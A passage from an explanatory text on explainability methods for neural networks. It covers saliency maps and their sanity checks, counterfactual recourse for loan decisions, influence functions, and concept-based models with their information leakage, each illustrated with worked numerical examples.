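Here $y$ is the score for the class, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −1. In a cell where their values are 4 and 1, the heatmap shows 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. In a cell where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −3 and the heatmap shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues replace negative sums with 0 because regions with negative sums probably belong to other classes.

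Converting VGG-16, a common network, for use with CAM raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%, whereas Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged. Grad-CAM also works for any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption, so developers can adapt it to pairs of faces. Its heatmaps are coarse, however. In VGG-16, for example, the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the heatmap by a map from Guided Backpropagation and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

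### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion also works on a vendor's secret network, because it needs only inputs and outputs. It moves a grey square across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. Hiding each pixel of a 112-by-112-pixel face photograph in turn takes 12,544 runs, and Stefani and colleagues note that this approach can take hours per image. Non-overlapping squares of 8 by 8 pixels take 196 runs but give a coarser map.

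Hiding one region at a time fails when regions can replace each other. Suppose a model detects a face if at least one eye is visible. Hiding either eye alone doesn't change the model's output, so the heatmap is blank.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides regions in random combinations instead:

1. Make N small grids, and set each cell at random to 1 (visible) with probability p or to 0 (hidden).
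2. Enlarge each grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft transitions between cells, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random position. This is a mask.
3. Multiply the image by each mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and run the model on the result.
4. Multiply each mask by the score that the model gave, add up the masks and divide by N × p.

In symbols, the importance of pixel λ is

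$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is a mask and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The result estimates the average score among masked images in which that pixel is visible. In the example with the eyes, let each eye and the background be visible half the time, and let the score be 1 if the model detects a face and 0 if not. Whenever the left eye is visible the score is 1, so its importance is 1, and the same goes for the right eye. When the background is visible, at least one eye is visible three times out of four, so the background gets 0.75. RISE finds both eyes, though it gives the irrelevant background a high number too, and only the differences within a map mean anything.

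The method runs the model once per mask, so 4,000 masks require 4,000 runs per image, although the same runs can produce a heatmap for every class the model scores. Fewer masks give a noisier map. The soft, coarse masks keep the number of runs manageable. They also avoid switching single pixels on and off, which can shift a model's score sharply for no meaningful reason.

### What the network makes of a hidden region

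Both occlusion and RISE run the model on images unlike those in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall because the network has never processed anything like the altered image, rather than because the hidden part mattered. The alteration can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may apply the label "balloon" to an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background. In a face photograph, a dark bar across the eyes could have the same effect as sunglasses.

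Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it may remove too little. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods as different ways of removing features, and argue that only the conditional approach, familiar from Shapley values, is consistent with the rules of probability. For an image, this approach averages the scores over many versions of the hidden part that fit the rest of the picture. If the mouth of a face is hidden, a model has to generate plausible mouths to go with the visible eyes and nose, so the heatmap also depends on that model.

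Plain gradients and Grad-CAM use only the original image and don't have this problem. Integrated gradients has a milder form of it, because the line from a black baseline passes through very dark copies of the photograph.

| Method | Access needed | Resolution | Cost per heatmap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Internals | Pixel | One forward and one backward run | None |
| Integrated gradients | Internals | Pixel | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Usually a black image |
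| LRP | Internals, and a rule for each type of layer | Pixel | One forward and one backward run | Zero, implicitly, in the basic rule |
| Grad-CAM | Internals of a convolutional network | Coarse grid | One forward and part of a backward run | None |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | Size of the square | One run per position | Colour of the square |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | Between pixel and grid cell | Often thousands of runs | Black |

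A developer with full access can use the backward methods, which take much less computation. An outsider has to use occlusion or RISE, and should repeat the test with a different filling to see if the map changes.

### The sanity checks of 2018

A program that finds edges can outline a dog without any network, so a heatmap that outlines the dog can look like a good explanation of the label "dog" without being one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the model at all.

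The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, working from the output back to the first layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels but cannot learn how they relate to the images, because there is no real connection. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

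Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and both tests on smaller networks for digits and clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same even when every layer of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, but so many attributions changed sign that the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once. The outline persists because the formula multiplies by the pixel values, which copies the shape of the image into the map.

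Sixt and colleagues found that LRP with the z⁺ rule and several related methods fail too, while DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline through the network, passes. They explain that when relevance is passed on only in positive shares, each layer brings the relevance for different classes closer together, until in a deep network the maps are nearly identical. Suppose the relevance for "cat" starts on neuron A and the relevance for "dog" on neuron B. Each layer passes 70% of A's relevance to the next A and 30% to the next B, and passes 40% of B's relevance to the next A and 60% to the next B. After one layer, the cat's relevance is split 70 to 30 and the dog's 40 to 60. After three layers, the splits are 58 to 42 and 56 to 44. Sixt and colleagues show a photograph for which the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are almost identical.

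### What the critics replied

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network and a trained one may both respond to the digit, so similar maps may be correct. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. Maps from a random network covered both pictures, while maps from the trained one covered only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test as clearly as plain gradients did. By the same reasoning, aligned face photographs are poorly suited to the original test because each contains one centred face.

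*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two further criticisms. First, a method that returned random dots would score well, because its map would be completely different every time. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly change the output, in which case the map shouldn't change much either.

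Binder and colleagues also hid the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the sanity checks. Some of Binder's group had helped invent LRP, but their argument about noise is a mathematical proof, which doesn't depend on who makes it. They conclude that the sanity checks can show whether randomisation affects a map, but that nobody should use them to rank methods that pass.

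That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't justify the maps that failed most clearly. Intact lower layers cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps persisted when the whole network was random. Objections to randomisation also don't apply to the cat and the spaniel, because Sixt and colleagues made both maps from the same trained network. A method can also do well when researchers hide its top regions simply by tracing the main object, if the classifier uses that object. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, support this explanation by proving that in a random network with one large hidden layer, methods of this type approximately reproduce the input image. In their view, such maps show what information from the image the network used, rather than a score for each pixel.

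### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the weight test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check and cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a map can pass both and still be useless for the task.

Newer studies also show that a method's results on one network don't carry over to another. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease detector. Randomising the final classifier cut the rank correlation of Grad-CAM maps with the originals to 0.39, and randomising deeper layers cut it to between 0.15 and 0.18. SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.81 after the classifier and the last block of features were randomised. In *READ* (2026), all the methods tested on video networks of a newer type, called Mamba, produced substantially different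 maps after randomisation.

The result can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps by cosine, as face recognition compares embeddings. RISE maps hardly changed by this measure, although the ranking of their regions changed. Cosine is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 9, 8) and (8, 9, 10) rank three regions in opposite orders, but their cosine is 0.98. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar effect with LIME and KernelSHAP. Their maps ranked pixels very differently after randomisation but kept the same outlines, because the superpixels come from the image, not the network.

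Today the test makes sense as a minimum requirement, run with several measures of similarity and on images that contain more than one object. If a map still doesn't change, nobody should offer it as an explanation of that network.

### Transformers and attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with information from all the patches, in proportion to attention weights that add up to 1. Occlusion and RISE work unchanged because they need only inputs and outputs. LRP needs new rules for the attention layers, and Grad-CAM requires arranging the patches back into a grid. The maps usually highlight whole patches rather than single pixels.

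Methods that work on convolutional networks may not work on vision transformers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM had almost no sensitivity in its checks on two vision transformers. Some researchers change the network instead. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer built to provide maps of its patches, and those maps changed greatly when the weights were random.

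A heatmap of attention weights shows how much information a layer takes from each patch, but not how that information affects the score. Suppose one patch has an attention weight of 0.9 and its information would add 0.1 points to the score for "dog" at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and would add 5 points. The first patch adds 0.09 points and the second adds 0.5, so the second matters more even though it gets much less attention.

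Information also travels by routes other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed this out in 2017 for language networks that combined attention with a memory. In transformers, skip connections carry each patch's own information past the attention step. The attention weights in an ordinary image classifier are also the same whichever class someone asks about, so they cannot show why the output was "dog" rather than "cat".

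Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. This shows how information could have spread through the model, but not how it affected the output. Some versions add gradients to link the map to one class. *qZACH-ViT* tested one of these versions. Measured by cosine similarity, the maps from that version, like those from RISE, hardly changed when the model's weights were random, though the ranking of the patches did. Attention weights describe a real step in the computation and can help a developer trace where information went, but they don't explain an output unless someone also measures what that information contributed.

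### Where, but not what

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind. Their sharper maps bring out stripes and pointed ears, but the viewer still has to judge whether the network responded to the stripe pattern or to its colour or contrast. On a heatmap of a face, red on the nose could mean that the network responded to the nose's shape, a scar, a shadow or the glare of a flash. Matching the wrong person because of a shadow is a very different mistake from matching them because of the shape of their nose, but both could produce the same heatmap.

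A heatmap doesn't show how regions work together either. In the RISE example, either eye was enough for the model to detect a face. If the model needed both eyes, each eye would get 0.5 and the background 0.25, instead of 1 and 0.75. The eyes are 0.25 above the background in both cases, so the two heatmaps look the same once software has stretched the colours from the lowest value to the highest. To tell them apart, someone has to cover one eye and run the model again.

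## Counterfactuals and example-based explanations

LIME or SHAP can show a person refused credit that debt lowered their score, but not how much less debt would have got them approved. A counterfactual explanation gives that figure. Other methods explain an output using examples, such as typical cases or the training examples that influenced the prediction.

### The smallest change that would have worked

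Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what change would have altered a decision, for example that a loan refused at an income of £30,000 would have been approved at £45,000. Their motive was partly legal, since they argued that EU data protection law contained no binding right to an explanation and that companies had reasons to keep their algorithms secret. A company can give a counterfactual without disclosing how its model works, and the counterfactual can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

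To find one, a program keeps the trained model $f$ fixed and searches for an altered input $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired output $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original input $x$. The program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Suppose a lender approves a loan when 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 50, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 80 − 45 = 35. If $d$ is the sum of the changes, the search reduces debt, because cutting debt by a thousand euros adds 3 points and raising income by the same amount adds only 2. At λ = 0.1, debt falls by 4.44 and the score is 48.3. At λ = 1, debt falls by 4.94 and the score is 49.8. As λ grows, the reduction in debt approaches 5, which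 gives a score of exactly 50.

An extra 7.5 of income would also have been enough, and so would 3 more income with 3 less debt. There are infinitely many such combinations, and the choice of distance picks one:

| Distance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 5 less debt |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 2.3 more income and 3.5 less debt |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's standard deviation (20 for income, 10 for debt) | 7.5 more income |

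Wachter and colleagues used counterfactuals to explain a network that predicts law students' grades. For a student with an exam score of 30.5 and an earlier grade average of 3.3, measuring closeness by straight-line distance gave a counterfactual with a score of 31.2 and an average of 4.4, above the usual American maximum of 4.0. After they divided each change by that variable's standard deviation, the counterfactual was a score of 33.0 with the average unchanged.

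None of these answers is more correct than the others, so the lender or its software supplier chooses for the applicant. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods give clearly different counterfactuals, and recommends combining several methods for a more varied set. Wachter and colleagues also suggest offering several counterfactuals. This can help an applicant who can't earn more but can pay off debt.

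### Changes that a person can make

The first search on the law students' data also set race, recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Later methods therefore add requirements. According to *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024), a plausible counterfactual respects the constraints of reality, so it never makes anyone younger. Many programs try to keep counterfactuals plausible by staying close to known cases. This shows that somebody could be in the suggested position, but the applicant may still have no way to reach it.

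There is also a trade-off between plausibility and closeness to the original case. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 data sets and found that none was best on every criterion. Wachter's method and another called CADEX made small changes, but sometimes produced counterfactuals in regions of the data where real cases are rare. Methods that first learn how the data are distributed produced more plausible counterfactuals, but these were further from the original.

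An actionable counterfactual changes only what the person can change. *ElliCE* (2026) distinguishes fixed features, such as age, from those that can change only within a range or in one direction, such as level of education, which can't fall. Under these constraints, there may be no actionable counterfactual. A pensioner with a fixed income of 20 and no debts scores 40 with the lender above, and can do nothing to add 10 points. For linear models, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) introduced a tool that can prove that no actionable counterfactual exists.

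In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) measured how often people who are refused a loan have no way to get approved. For each person in three data sets, they listed every combination of features the person could reach and ran the model on all of them. Depending on the data and model, between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused people had no reachable combination that the model would approve. The study accounted only for limits that apply to everyone, so the true shares are probably higher.

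They then tested that 2018 tool and a popular program called DiCE. Between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people received impossible advice. The tools could hold a single feature fixed but could not enforce links between features, such as that a longer account history also makes the applicant older. On data about applicants for home-equity credit, DiCE also found no solution for 42.7% of the people refused by one model, though about half of them had one.

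The choice of model also affects how many refused people have no way to get a loan. On the home-equity data, two models were about equally accurate, but one left 31.3% of refused people without options, while the other, an XGBoost model (which combines many decision trees), left 22.3%. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), an XGBoost model left 53.1% without options on the same data. The figures for the other two types of model were identical in both papers, so the difference probably comes from how XGBoost was trained. A lender can therefore leave fewer people without options by comparing these figures before it chooses a model.

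Cheon and colleagues also tested the common practice of sending refused applicants a list of their most important features. For a linear model on the home-equity data, 41.0% of refused people could have got the loan by changing one feature, and another 36.8% by changing several. But 92.7% of the four-feature lists from LIME, and 77.3% of those from SHAP, contained no feature that would have been enough to change by itself.

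Even a correct counterfactual can mislead if it describes a single point. One applicant in the study was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%, so someone told to reach 66% could have been refused again if they reduced their credit use further. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

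That second counterfactual is bad advice, but it strongly suggests that something is wrong with the model. The same is true of "you would have got the loan if you were younger". A program that returns only actionable changes will leave this out, even though it might be the applicant's best ground for a complaint. Applicants who want to contest a decision need to see counterfactuals about features they can't change, listed separately from the advice.

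### When one change causes another

The programs so far treat features as if people could change them independently. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can require a larger change than necessary. In their example, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, for a total of $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual is a salary of $100,000 with savings unchanged. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to get the loan (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

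The advice can also fail because of side effects. If the applicant who scored 35 takes a second job that pays 7.5 but has to borrow 3 for a car to get there, the new score is 95 − 54 = 41, and the lender refuses again. Karimi and colleagues prove that making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those changes affect no other feature. They propose searching instead for the action that takes the least effort, and using a causal model to calculate its effects.

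This approach requires someone to know the causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) says that such knowledge is generally limited, so it averages over many possible models to estimate how likely an action is to work. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and because a person checking a file for errors doesn't need one. That is a good defence when the person is contesting a decision, since correcting a debt that the lender recorded as 15 when it was really 10 has no side effects. But the objection by Karimi and colleagues still applies to advice about the future.

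### When the lender retrains the model

By the time an applicant has paid down the debt, the lender may be using a new model. Suppose retraining changes the weight of debt from 3 to 3.2. The applicant who reduced their debt to 10 now scores 80 − 32 = 48, and the lender refuses again. The closest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to such changes because it only just reaches the threshold. Reducing the debt to 9 would have left some margin, with a new score of 51.2.

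Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested counterfactuals from several methods against eight kinds of change to the model, including new training data, a different random start and a different network design. Only 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid on average, depending on the data set, although none of the eight kinds of change altered more than about 5% of the model's predictions on average. The table gives results for the home-equity data.

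| Method | Still valid after a model change | Average size of the change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest known case with the desired output | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE, which checks each counterfactual against 32 retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, which requires stable outputs for nearby inputs | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX with a stricter limit | 100.0% | 1.37 |

The reliable methods required changes at least twice as large as Wachter's. Guarantees of validity can also be narrow. The method APΔS guarantees that counterfactuals stay valid when the network's parameters shift slightly. On a breast cancer data set, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such shifts, but only 11% did after retraining from a different random start.

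A lender can also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever the next model's output. This needs no new algorithm. The lender, which decides when to retrain, then bears the risk of retraining, and the applicant doesn't have to make a larger change to guard against it.

### Contrastive explanations

Some researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" to mean the same thing. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, prefer "contrastive", because in statistics a counterfactual describes what would have happened in the world if something had been different. The programs that generate these explanations usually change only the model's input.

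The term also fits Miller's point that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. If the refused applicant asks why the lender approved their brother, who also earns 40 but owes only 8, the answer is debt, the only input to the model that differs between them. The brother scores 80 − 24 = 56. If the applicant asked instead about a sister who earns 50 and also owes 15, the answer would be income.

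The contrastive explanation method (CEM), which Dhurandhar and colleagues published in 2018, is a narrower kind of contrastive explanation that also names what had to be absent. It looks for a pertinent positive, a small part of the input that is enough to produce the output, and a pertinent negative, a small addition that would have changed the output. In a picture of a handwritten 4 with an open top, the strokes are the pertinent positive, and a line that would close the top and make it a 9 is the pertinent negative. Likewise, the brother got his loan partly because he did not have more than 2 of further debt.

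CEM uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, to keep the additions realistic. The autoencoder is better at rebuilding inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that an addition is unrealistic. CEM works best when absence has an obvious meaning, like the blank background around a digit. In a colour photograph, a developer has to decide which pixel values represent absence, as when choosing a baseline.

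### Prototypes and criticisms

People often explain a category by giving an example. A prototype is a case that represents many others, and a criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly. *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced a method for finding both. The method measures the similarity between every pair of cases, then adds prototypes one at a time so that their distribution matches the whole data set's as closely as possible. It then selects criticisms from the places where the match is still poor.

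Among applicants refused by a lender, the prototypes might be salaried people with large debts, and a criticism might be a self-employed person with no debt and an irregular income. Without the criticism, a reader would conclude that the lender refuses only people in debt. However, such examples describe the data, and they reveal something about the model only if the method selects them by the model's outputs or measures similarity with the model's internal features.

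Some networks make the comparison part of the computation. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues describe one for recognising bird species, called ProtoPNet. It works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of feature lists, one for each region.
2. The network compares every region with a set of learned prototypes, each belonging to one species, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
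3. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

During training, the program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the most similar region from a training photograph of its species, so a person can look at the prototype. If a bird's head has a similarity of 4 to one prototype with a weight of 1.5, and its wing has a similarity of 1 to another with a weight of 0.5, the species gets (4 × 1.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 6.5 points. These contributions are exact, unlike those in a post-hoc explanation.

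The similarities are still hard to interpret because two pictures side by side, like a heatmap, show which region mattered but not which property of that region.

### Which training examples changed the prediction

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would have changed if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without that example would show this directly, but doing so for every example is usually infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Developers use the estimates to find mislabelled examples, among other things.

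The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example $z$ on a test case $z'$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one case, and θ* are the trained parameters. The gradient on the right measures how sensitive the loss on the training example is to each parameter. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around θ*, and its inverse converts that gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. The gradient on the left converts that movement into a change in the test loss. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated change if the example is removed. A positive result means that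 the example helped. Some papers, including *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of giving the example more weight.

A model with one parameter shows the calculation. For every borrower, it predicts the average payment delay in 100 past cases, which is 6 days. The loss is half the squared error, so $H$ is 1. One past borrower was 26 days late, and the gradient for that case is 6 − 26 = −20. For a new borrower who pays 5 days late, the gradient is 6 − 5 = 1. Removing the 26-day case changes the new borrower's loss by an estimated 1 × (−20) / 100 = −0.20, which means that case made the prediction worse. Retraining without it lowers the average to 5.80 days and the loss by 0.18, close to the estimate.

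The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that deep networks usually violate this, because their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions and developers rarely train them to the minimum. The usual fixes to $H$ change what the formula estimates. For a model with ten million parameters, $H$ also has 100 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it.

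*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The cause is less clear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues also examined the procedures used to check the estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). Retraining is a noisy check because two runs on the same data can produce different models. Removing one example at a time can also miss joint effects. If a data set contains two copies of a photograph, removing both may change the prediction even though removing just one does not.

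Newer estimators are much better at predicting the effect of removing groups of examples. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, then work backwards through every training step to calculate the influence exactly. They removed random sets of 1% of an image classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. MAGIC's predictions of the new losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their tests because it scales poorly to many test cases. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026)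 addresses the scaling problem by estimating the influences on many cases with limited computation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) replaces the classical formula and lets developers keep the rest of their procedure.

An accurate estimate still doesn't show what the model learned from an example. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three faster approximations ranked those sentences highly. The top examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. For facts, they cite earlier work in which one of these approximations was worse than keyword search at finding the supporting text. A developer who suspects that a few examples were influential can check by retraining once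 without them, but an affected person can't, and the examples may be other people's private files.

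## Explaining a network through its concepts and internal features

A heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered to a network, but not which properties of those parts mattered. People think of such properties as concepts, like "striped" or "narrow nose". Researchers can look for a named concept inside a trained network, build a network that must base its decisions on named concepts, or search a network for patterns and name them afterwards.

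### Testing for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers that its neurons compute. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst takes five steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
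3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. Compute the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise. This is the TCAV score, short for testing with concept activation vectors.

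In symbols,

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a_x) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of photographs}}$$

where $a_x$ stands for the activations for photograph $x$, $h$ computes the zebra score from them, and $v$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the layer has two neurons and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), then $S$ is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), $S$ is −0.2. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 zebras, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the signs count, so a concept that adds a tiny amount for every zebra gets the highest possible score.

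Even unrelated pictures produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for "fire engine", the concept "female" for "apron", and a person's race for "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained either network to recognise gender or race. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease had a high TCAV score for the mild grade. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the score gave a doctor a specific fault to correct.

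Kim and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

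A concept vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. Likewise, if most of the examples for "narrow nose" show people of one ethnicity, the vector may represent ethnicity as much as noses. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) describes a further problem with faces. Every face has an age and points in some direction, so it is hard to find examples with and without such a concept. Nose width has the same problem, because someone has to decide where "narrow" begins.

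### Deciding from named concepts

TCAV can show that a network is sensitive to a concept, but the network may also use many things that nobody tested. A concept bottleneck model is meant to prevent this. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the model into two parts, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, predicts named concepts from the image, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray. The second part, $f$, computes the output, such as an arthritis grade, from those predictions alone. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur prediction can change it and see how the grade changes.

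Developers can train the two parts independently, with $f$ learning from the correct concept labels, or jointly, by minimising

$$\text{error in the output} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

Koh and colleagues ran tests on knee x-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified | Bird attributes wrong |
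|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | Does not apply |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. Kumar and colleagues built an early model of this kind for face recognition in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate.

*AlignFace* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of faces. It estimates how much two faces differ in each named attribute, converts each difference into a contribution with a learned curve, and combines the contributions as an additive model does. The curves never decrease, so a larger difference in an attribute never makes the faces count as more alike. This explains AlignFace's own similarity measure, which is meant to match human judgement, but not the score from a border agency's existing system.

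### Information that leaks past the names

Concept predictions are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and the number for one concept can also carry information about another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show this with a model that should output "yes" if either of two concepts is present. Suppose it gives the first concept a value of 0.1 when both are absent and 0.4 when only the second is present. Both values round to "absent", so the prediction for the first concept looks accurate, but the rest of the model can use the difference between them to detect the second concept. Correcting 0.4 to 0 also erases that information.

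Parisini and colleagues distinguish this leakage between concepts from leakage of information about the output. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor would then see a recommendation that appears to be based on the grade, but changing the grade would affect the output for reasons unrelated to its clinical meaning.

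Leakage increased when training put little weight (λ) on the concepts. In the two-concept example, it was moderate at λ = 1 and strong at λ = 0.01. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their joint bird model, so leakage may explain part of its advantage over the independent model, although the same λ can have different effects in different tasks.

Passing on only "present" or "absent" for each concept stops this kind of leak but usually lowers accuracy. Concept embedding models instead give each concept a list of numbers, which tends to make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Leakage also varies between newer designs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in one existing type and no sign of it in the design it proposes.

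*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage lacks useful information, and a patient may prefer the leaky model's more accurate recommendation. But a person who wants to contest a decision is worse off with a leaky model than with an openly opaque one, because the reasons the leaky model displays may not be the ones that determined the decision.

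### Why a single neuron rarely has one meaning

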